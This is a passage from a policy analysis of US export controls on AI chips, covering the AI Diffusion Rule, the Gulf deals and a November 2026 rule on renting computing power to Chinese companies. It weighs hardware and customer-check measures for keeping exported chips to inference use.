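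H200 sales are harder to defend under any version of the original policy. Leicht's case for the H20 starts from an agreement to keep frontier training chips out of China and supply the inference chips its economy needs. The H200 is good at both training and inference, and Chinese officials have reportedly reserved it for training. Supporters could still argue that the sales ease tensions or earn Nvidia money, but they would also have to accept that the sales help China develop frontier models.

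## Rules for American chips in third-country data centers

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training financial and scientific models on about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in other Southeast Asian data centers. A company that sells chips to such a data center may not know who will rent them or for what purpose.

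Until recently, American export controls mostly did not cover these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Since January 2025 the government has tried limits on the size of foreign clusters, a warning about training, negotiated agreements with Gulf states, and a limit on how much computing power Chinese companies can rent.

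### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, argued that training the most advanced models took large clusters of advanced chips, and that developers planned to build far larger clusters by the end of the decade. It concluded that the government could control the spread of these models by controlling where companies built the clusters and stored the models' weights. The rule placed no new restrictions on apps and programming interfaces (APIs), so customers could still use the best American models through them.

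The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, generally needed only to certify that they would follow certain conditions. Licence applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on quantity. The table converts the main limits into numbers of H100s and shows how much training those chips could do in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed.

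| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Whole country, ordinary licences, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 269,900 | 9.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

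To be validated, a company had to accept strict security measures and pass a government review. Officials set its limit about 12 months behind the cluster they expected frontier training to need. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that lag should leave the company with about a fifth of the compute of a frontier run. The limit for the end of 2026 is 18% of a current frontier run by the higher estimate of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, but about 90% by the lower estimate of 10²⁷. The limits depended on a forecast, and officials planned to review them only once a year.

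These limits applied to all advanced chips regardless of use, so a company running inference for customers used up its allowance as quickly as one training models. Officials justified the rule by pointing to what training requires, but most of it limited total compute.

A few provisions did depend on training. Buyers in the 18 partner countries had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule's controls on model weights. Those controls started at 10²⁶ training operations, which about 29,000 H100s could perform in 100 days, or 8,000 in a year. The limit therefore depended on the length of a rental as well as the number of chips, and a provider could exceed it by renewing a modest contract several times with the same chips.

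The company limits were also based on the assumption that a frontier run needed a single large cluster. Each limit applied to one company in one country, so a company could have reached it in several countries, and several companies could have reached it in the same country. At the end of 2026, the chips in three full allocations could have performed 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Methods for training across distant sites would make it easier to combine allocations, though nobody has tested those methods at that scale.

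Under the rule, an American company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. This would have limited how much inference the company could move abroad, even if it ran every site itself.

The rule also introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models. An inference data center has to hold the weights of the models it runs, and officials thought weight theft was a greater risk than chip diversion because a thief could immediately copy the weights anywhere. They also recognized that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so they allowed this under strict security conditions.

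Companies were to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster. A new rule formally removed most of the original rule in November 2026, including the controls on weights. The safety of weights in a foreign data center now depends largely on the developer's security and on any conditions in the chips' licences.

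### The May 2025 statement on training

When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued a policy statement on advanced chips used to train AI models. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The warning was based on existing controls against weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it applied only if the supplier also knew that the model would serve one of those purposes. It also covered chips already abroad if their use changed.

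Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the statement depended on what the chips were used for. This made it hard to apply, because suppliers rarely know what a tenant's finished model will be for. The financial and scientific models that INF Tech was reportedly training would probably not have met the statement's test.

Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty, because the operator of a site that only generates rollouts could plausibly say that it runs inference and does no training.

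### The Gulf agreements

In the Gulf, the United States has relied more on who operates the data centers. Its preliminary agreement with the UAE reportedly covers up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American cloud companies would operate most of the rest.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made an agreement of this size difficult. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000. If G42's 100,000 chips were B200s, one year's deliveries would come to 3.6 billion TPP, within the limit of 4.3 billion for a validated company at the end of 2026. A second year's deliveries would bring the total to 7.2 billion, well above the 2027 limit. The American companies' 400,000 chips a year would have counted towards the 7% that each company could place in one country.

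G42's share alone would provide substantial training capacity. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 B200s could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than the estimated total used to train Grok 4. Abu Dhabi also has organisations experienced in training models, including the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models.

Public descriptions of the agreement cover security in more detail than permitted uses, and they include no rule limiting the sites to inference. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes a condition of "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Such requirements can help prevent smuggling and unauthorised access, but G42 could meet them in full while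 training its own model.

Chips that American companies operate are better suited to an export hedge, as long as the host country, which controls the land and the electricity supply, doesn't take over the sites.

In October 2023 the United States extended its chip licensing to three groups of countries, including D:4, which covers the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restores the earlier licence requirements for those groups. Officials can therefore change the terms for new chips, but licensing gives them less control over chips that a Gulf company already owns.

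### The November 2026 rule

The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026, shortly after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed's chips are in Southeast Asian data centers, and American officials suspect the company of diverting some to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

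The rule leaves the 2009 position on cloud computing partly intact, because it requires a licence for supplying the chips, not for renting out their computing power. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the requirement can still apply to a supplier that avoids asking how the chips will be used.

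Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid:

- *Linked sites.* An operator must add together data centers that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.
- *Changes of use.* If a site starts serving these customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- *Foreign equipment.* Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster says that this exemption doesn't apply here, so building the chips into a foreign server makes no difference.
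- *Existing services.* Data centers that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

Officials will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

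Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. American cloud companies can therefore expand in these countries more easily than local ones.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips each have the same score as a B200, they total about seven times the threshold. The table shows how long 758 H100s, just under the limit, would need for some known training jobs. The DeepSeek figures use the company's own count of chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. The Grok 4 figure assumes 40% of peak speed.

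| Training job | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| Post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 266,000 chip-hours or more | at least 15 days |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.664 million chip-hours | 146 days |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 53 years |

The threshold therefore blocks frontier pre-training but allows much other work. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s without its supplier needing a licence under this provision, download a strong open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning. Over a year, it could use the same chips to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training more than twice.

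TPP measures speed, so a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold with 24,000 chip-hours, while one who rents 750 all year stays below it with 6.6 million. A limit on chip-hours would better match the amount of training a customer could do, but operators would need to keep a running total for each customer, whereas they can check a limit on speed before signing a contract.

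The threshold would also restrict inference. If 758 H100s ran a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% of their peak speed, they could generate about 32 million 1,000-token answers a day. That is plenty for most businesses, but a service giving a billion answers a day would need 31 times that capacity. Large Chinese companies that want to serve customers from data centers in Southeast Asia would therefore usually need licensed suppliers.

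By the same measure, the threshold equals about 5,070 H20s, which would be much better than 760 H100s at generating text and rollouts. But H20s may not count toward it at all. The rule covers chips in export class 3A090 and equipment containing them. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's description of that class, a chip needs a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Unless officials have changed the definition since, a third-country data center could apparently rent a Chinese company any number of H20s without triggering this control, though other controls may still apply.

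### Whether the rule separates training from inference

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its purpose in the summary as making it harder for these companies to train advanced models. The broader explanation that follows refers to computing power for "training or running" such models and cites harms, such as cyber-espionage and disinformation, that a finished model could cause through inference alone.

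The test that Morrison Foerster and Wiley describe depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered, with no separate allowance for inference. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s to answer shoppers' questions, its supplier needs a licence, as it would if the company were training a model. The exception for recommender systems also depends on the application rather than on whether the chips are used for training or inference, since companies both train and run these systems.

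For Chinese tenants, the government has thus largely stopped distinguishing between training and inference, as an export hedge would require. Like any limit on total compute, the rule covers rollouts and displacement without officials having to decide whether they count as training. But officials must still decide which applications to approve, and in doing so they may well ask about the intended use.

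Those decisions will determine how strict the policy is. The same government gave Chinese companies H200 allowances of up to 132 times the threshold each, mostly for chips to be kept outside mainland China. If officials approve rentals as generously, the main effect of the new rule will be that they learn who is using the chips.

### Objections from industry

Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests focusing on the threshold and on how operators must add up linked sites. A cloud company with a worldwide network may have to treat all of it as one data center, because cloud companies routinely balance work between sites. To avoid that, it might have to put its Chinese customers on separate equipment, which would leave more chips idle when demand changed.

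As chips improve, a fixed threshold will also affect installations with fewer servers. Twelve million TPP is about 95 servers with eight H100s each, but only 42 servers with eight B200s. The limit on computing power is unchanged, but ordinary business uses of AI are growing, so a limit that seems generous in 2026 could cover routine services within a few years. Raising it would help those services but also allow larger training runs.

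Some operators can also reasonably complain that the rule is unfair. They bought chips when the government's published position was that cloud access wasn't an export, and they now have 90 days to get permission for contracts they already hold. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of such past arrangements "significant but contestable". The stated penalty mostly threatens an operator's future chip supplies, which may be easier to defend in court than punishing it for past rentals, but a growing data center could find it just as serious.

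Congress could provide a firmer legal basis by explicitly extending export controls to remote access, as a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that has passed the House would do. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects closer scrutiny of foreign cloud customers, including more identity checks and records of individual transactions. The November rule will impose some of that burden anyway, since overseas data centers must identify their end users to know whether it applies.

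Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule focused more on lost sales and relations with friendly countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted in its comments that export controls are an important tool for national security, so the dispute was over how to design them. The November rule restricts far fewer buyers but may still upset the five countries that now need licences, especially as the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. If their companies turn to Chinese suppliers, the United States will lose some of the adoption that exports were supposed to bring.

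### What the rule leaves open

Kryś and colleagues warn that a determined customer could still split a training run across unrelated providers. The requirement to add up linked sites works well when one company operates them all, but it is less clear how it applies when the tenant links them. A Chinese developer that rented 757 H100s from each of eight providers and used low-communication training could do the equivalent of about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, even if splitting the run raised the compute needed by half. That is roughly four times the training compute reported for Hunyuan-Large. Matching Grok 4 in the same time would take more than 190 such providers, so this gap in the rules matters much more for mid-sized models than for frontier ones.

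A company can also buy a model's output without renting chips. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which might include an API, but the threshold is so high that few API customers would reach it. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using a set of examples containing 4.3 billion tokens. A model with 37 billion active parameters could generate that many tokens on 758 H100s in about an hour and a half at 8% of peak speed, or in 15 hours if the developer kept only a tenth of the output. Distillation needs so little computing power that a compute limit can't do much about it. The provider would have to detect it from the pattern of a customer's requests.

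The rule also seems not to cover chips inside the United States, since the licence requirement applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad. A Chinese company might therefore face fewer restrictions renting chips in Virginia than in Malaysia. It would gain the same computing power either way, but renting in the United States is a smaller risk because the American government can watch and stop a domestic provider more easily.

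The largest gap concerns companies from the host country. The limit on rentals depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it doesn't apply to an Emirati or Malaysian company that trains a model for its own use. The limit does cover training commissioned by a Chinese company, because the rule refers to computing power provided "to or for" such a company. But a company from the host country could train a model independently and publish the weights, which a Chinese developer could then download.

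Chip licences partly fill this gap. Malaysian companies now need a licence for new purchases, as do companies in the countries that the earlier controls covered, and officials can attach conditions on training to each licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by limiting how many chips such companies could own, even those with no connection to China. Whether the change is a mistake depends on what the United States wants to prevent. If the concern is China's access to computing power, the new rule is better targeted and burdens other countries less. If the aim is to keep frontier training in a small group of countries, as Egan proposed, the rental limit would not stop a friendly government from building a frontier model with chips it has bought.

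## Ways to keep exported compute to inference

The design of a few chips prevents them from training a large model, but most of the AI chips that American companies export can do both training and inference. To keep those chips to inference, an exporter has to limit how they connect, monitor what they run, or control who uses them.

Ansari rated many such measures in a 2026 taxonomy of hardware controls. A measure is deployable if working systems exist, near-term if it still needs engineering but no basic research, in need of research and development (R&D) if nobody has a working prototype, and speculative if it is only a concept. The ratings involve judgement. A second rater who checked seven ratings in Ansari's companion taxonomy of inference controls, which uses the same scale, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

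The last column of the table refers to the objection's three claims: that inference substitutes for training, that it is part of training, and that inference sites can be joined or converted.

| Measure | What it observes or limits | Readiness | Main cost | Claims it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking limits | Data passing between groups of chips | Near-term in network equipment, speculative on the chip | Inspections, restricted image and video output | Joining and conversion, a little of "part of training" |
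| Workload recognition | Power, memory and utilization | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term with others | Tamper-resistant readings, false alarms | Conversion |
| Provider reporting | Customers and their chip-hours | Deployable for billing records, near-term for identity checks | Privacy, coordination between providers | All three, for customers it excludes |
| American operation | Who may use the site | Deployable | Less control for the host | All three, while control lasts |
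| Weight custody | Which models the site can run | Needs R&D for strong hardware protection | Heavy security | Mainly substitution |
| Expiring licences | How long the chips keep working | Needs R&D | New chips, host countries' objections | All three, once a licence lapses |

### Limits on linking chips

Under RAND's "fixed set" proposal, as Ansari describes it, a chip could exchange data quickly only with a preauthorised group of other chips, called a pod. A pod could still serve customers over slow outside connections, because text needs little bandwidth, but several pods would struggle to train one model together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

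In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated how slow a pod's outside connection should be. Their example used pods of 128 H100s and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. In inference, the text entering a pod is about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less. They assumed that low-communication methods could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second, and suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second. Inference would run normally under that limit, but training across pods would take about 100 times as long, even with those methods.

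Newer methods reduce that margin. Combining Covenant-72B's compression with an exchange every 500 steps would cut the traffic about 36,000-fold and reduce the slowdown to about 29-fold. No large run has combined the two, and a 29-fold slowdown would still stretch a 100-day run to about eight years. But the trend supports the warning in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that such limits may quickly become less effective.

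A looser limit could already fail. Ansari mentions a proposal to allow just under 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second outside the pod, which came out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. That is nearly 8,000 times Scher and Thiergart's figure, and more than the 1 to 5 gigabits a second that sites needed in simulations of Streaming DiLoCo. A pod of 128 H100s has 10.2 terabytes of memory, enough for the 6.5 terabytes that training a 405-billion-parameter model commonly takes. A site with 100,000 H100s, divided into 781 pods, could therefore train a single model across them, though inefficiently. If Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss holds for so many pods, the site could do the equivalent of about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly a quarter of what it could do as a single cluster.

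The strict limit would also slow some reinforcement learning. The learner in INTELLECT-2 sent out 62 gigabytes of new weights about every 22 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, that transfer would take almost six days. Sending only the 5% or so of weights that change would still take about seven hours.

It would do little to stop a pod from generating synthetic data, because the model loads its weights once and then sends out only text. The 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 could leave a single pod in about 38 hours. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limit wouldn't prevent inference that produces training data.

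They rate the method as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years. Inspectors would check the network equipment in person and watch it with cameras, without seeing the operator's code or weights. Loading the Llama model at 1 megabit a second would take 75 days, so a switch would have to open a fast connection now and then, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to make sure the connection stayed open only briefly and that the pods didn't use it to exchange training updates.

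Customers would also lose some services, since the connection may be too slow for images and video. Models that outgrow the pod are a harder problem, because the exporter would have to allow larger pods, which would be more useful for training.

### Recognising training from outside

Limits on linking chips restrict the hardware regardless of what it is used for. Workload recognition leaves the hardware unrestricted and uses physical readings to try to tell whether the chips are being used for training.

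Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the most thorough test so far of whether GPU readings can reveal training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. A classifier using these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on the 1,396 runs that produced enough data.

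The program has to look for patterns over time. In a separate test on one type of H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory as training does. These included prefill, the reading of prompts.

Collecting the readings adds almost nothing to the running time, whereas a more detailed profiling tool that other researchers used adds 1,200–5,300%. The readings also reveal nothing about the customer's data or weights. But an operator who controls the software could falsify them, so an exporter would need chips that protect the readings, sign them and verify the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines with up to eight chips, so their results may not apply exactly to a large cluster.

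False alarms would be common at a large site. The program misclassified about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a site with 12,500 eight-chip servers, none of them training, would have about 380 servers flagged as training at any moment. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of servers that seem to be training together, but they would then be more likely to miss small training jobs.

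A power meter outside the building could help detect training without relying on data from the chips. During ordinary training, the chips pause together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in a whole site's electricity use. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two readings a second. Because it detects the rhythm rather than training itself, other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off.

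Both methods become less accurate when an operator disguises the work. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest cases. But in small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that defeated the meter increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93–267%. Even that disguise failed on most runs after a day of monitoring.

These methods address the claim that operators can convert inference sites to training. They may also help with runs split across several sites, because the chips at each site still train in step, so each site should show its own rhythm. An exporter would need a meter at every site, including the small ones.

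### Rollouts are inference

A chip that only generates rollouts is doing inference, so a classifier that works correctly will label its workload as inference. Improving the classifier would only make it apply that label more reliably.

Rahman and Tajdari's data don't show how their program would treat rollouts, because none of their 1,404 runs is reinforcement learning or rollout generation. The 867 training runs are ordinary training on one or several chips, fine-tuning and disguised training. The 352 inference runs cover language models, image classification and other media, and the remaining 185 runs are other computing or idle chips. The closest match to rollouts is the 264 runs of language-model inference, which are labeled "inference".

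The two kinds of work also share software. Gao and colleagues observe that serving and reinforcement learning teams often develop one inference program together. When they trained agents, 77–86% of the tokens were text that the model read rather than wrote. Power readings from such work could look much like those from serving a customer whose agents read a lot of documents.

Serving a model to users and generating rollouts for training do differ in some ways outside the chip. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two. A serving company can't choose which requests arrive, and it changes its model only occasionally. A developer generating rollouts chooses the tasks, knows the whole batch in advance, returns to the same tasks many times and changes the weights after every step or every few steps.

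An inspector who could read the requests would notice many attempts at the same problems, but few customers would let an inspector read them. Frequent new weights are easier to detect without reading the requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. At INTELLECT-2's pace, new weights would arrive at an average of about 380 megabits a second, far more than a pod needs for text. Sending only the changes would reduce this to perhaps 20 megabits a second, which might still stand out at a small site but not at a large one.

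Even this clue is missing when a site uses a fixed model to generate synthetic data. It is also missing in displacement, which no measurement at the exported site could reveal, because the site does serve customers.

An exporter therefore has to decide whether generating training data is an acceptable use. If it isn't, the licence has to prohibit it and inspectors need evidence of where the output goes. An exporter that allows it accepts that the site will contribute to someone's training, and still has to determine whose.

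### Knowing the customer

Cloud providers already hold much of the evidence about whose model a site is improving. According to Ansari, their billing and operating records show the type of chip, the chip-hours used, the network layout, power and bandwidth. These records are the most readily available form of monitoring, but they don't cover companies that own their chips, and no single provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

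Know-your-customer checks, modelled on banking rules, would also give providers the customer's identity, its real owners and the stated purpose of the work. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, so a warning at a tenth of that would come at 7 million. A provider that counted all chip-hours would include those used for rollouts without having to identify them.

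The customer arguably matters more than the workload. If a shopping company and a frontier developer each rent 10,000 chips and run only inference, readings from the chips may look the same, but the consequences for frontier AI development are very different. A provider that knows who its customers are can tell the two apart. It can also limit displacement by refusing a customer that would use the rented chips to free its other chips for training. Refusing access also limits substitution, because the customer can't use the extra inference to get better answers without more training.

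Customers' identity is a real problem, as Alibaba's and ByteDance's use of data centers in Southeast Asia shows. AI Frontiers argues that countries without their own plans for imported chips may rent them out, and that Chinese developers would probably be the largest customers outside the United States. Even if a perfect classifier showed that tenants of the Southeast Asian data centers were doing no training, much of what concerns American officials would remain. In line with this reasoning, the November 2026 rule bases its limit on where the customer is headquartered.

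Identity checks can fail because a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and the case of Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to establish who ultimately uses the chips. Smaller transactions are even harder to check. Ansari points out that training customers tend to be large companies that commit to long jobs, whereas inference providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Checking the owner behind every inference account would cost far more per unit of computing power than checking training customers, and would intrude on many more people.

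Customer checks also reveal little about how an approved customer uses the compute. As under the November rule, a company from the host country could pass every check and train a frontier model for itself. The argument for customer checks is therefore strongest when the exporter is worried about who benefits. If any new frontier model would be a problem, the exporter also needs information about the workload.

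### Who runs the site

An exporting country can check customers more easily if one of its own companies runs the data center. That company signs the contracts, keeps the records and can cut off a tenant. Providers already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips in ordinary business, so Ansari rates this control as deployable. The AI Diffusion Rule also relied on this control. Its system of validated companies mainly covered the large American cloud providers, according to SemiAnalysis (2025).

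This arrangement addresses more of the objection than chip measurements can. If the tenant is an American laboratory, displacement and rollouts both add to American training. American ownership alone isn't enough, because an American operator can rent to a rival as easily as any other operator can. The operator also earns money from its tenants, which gives it some reason not to check closely who they are.

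The arrangement makes host countries less independent, because they have limited say over equipment that their economies may come to depend on. Ansari notes that countries worried about American dominance already resist compute controls. A government that wants its own AI industry may prefer weaker chips that it controls. The exporter would then lose some of the adoption that the hedge was meant to win.

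### Custody of the weights

A host that takes over a site gets its chips, but if the developer can keep the weights of its best models secret, the host has to use open-weight models instead. Keeping the weights secret limits what the host can achieve with extra inference and denies it a strong starting point for reinforcement learning and distillation, but it doesn't stop the host from training an open model.

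One safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave the site, so that copying the weights takes a long time. Scher and Thiergart discuss this idea and cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit per parameter and repair the damage with further training. A model with a trillion parameters would then take up 125 gigabytes. At the limit of 1 megabit per second suggested for a single pod, copying it would take almost 12 days.

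A large site needs a much faster connection. A site with 100,000 H100s serving a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% of the chips' peak speed would send out about 1.6 gigabits of text a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could steal the model in about ten minutes. Upload limits therefore work better on small groups of chips than on a whole data center. Guards also have to keep anyone from carrying out the storage drives.

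Hardware can also keep the weights encrypted while the chips use them. Nvidia has included this protection since the H100. Ansari found that the available versions didn't yet cover work spread over several chips, which large models need, and that designers of these systems generally don't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Protection good enough for a data center in a potentially hostile country still needs R&D. Until it exists, a developer can run older or smaller models abroad for foreign customers and keep the newest at home, though this makes the foreign site less attractive.

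### Licences that expire

Expiring licences would give the exporter some control over the chips even after it lost control of the building. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a security module that lets a chip work only while it has a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The exporter could refuse to renew the key if the owner had acquired the chip illegally or blocked an inspection. Some commercial products already use this kind of hardware licence.

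In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. A seized site with 100,000 H100s would perform like one with 1,000. A 30-day licence would leave the host at most 30 days of full use, enough for about 10²⁶ training operations if the site was ready to train on the first day. If the site first needed a new network, which might take three to nine months, the licences would run out before training began. Rollouts could start almost immediately, so the exporter would want much shorter licences to limit them.

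The circuits can take up a small share of the chip. One design spreads about 10,000 security blocks across it, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. A national laboratory could probably defeat the lock on a single chip, but Ansari thinks that altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive. A design flaw that attackers could exploit on every chip, or sabotage during manufacturing, would be more dangerous.

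Time is a larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, expiring licences would reach most chips between 2032 and 2034. They would not affect the chips that customers already own.

To speed this up, CNAS later suggested that the Commerce Department exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes applying new restrictions only to less secure chips. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to build the features. Their customers would still have to accept chips that a foreign government could effectively switch off, and some would look for a supplier that didn't require this.
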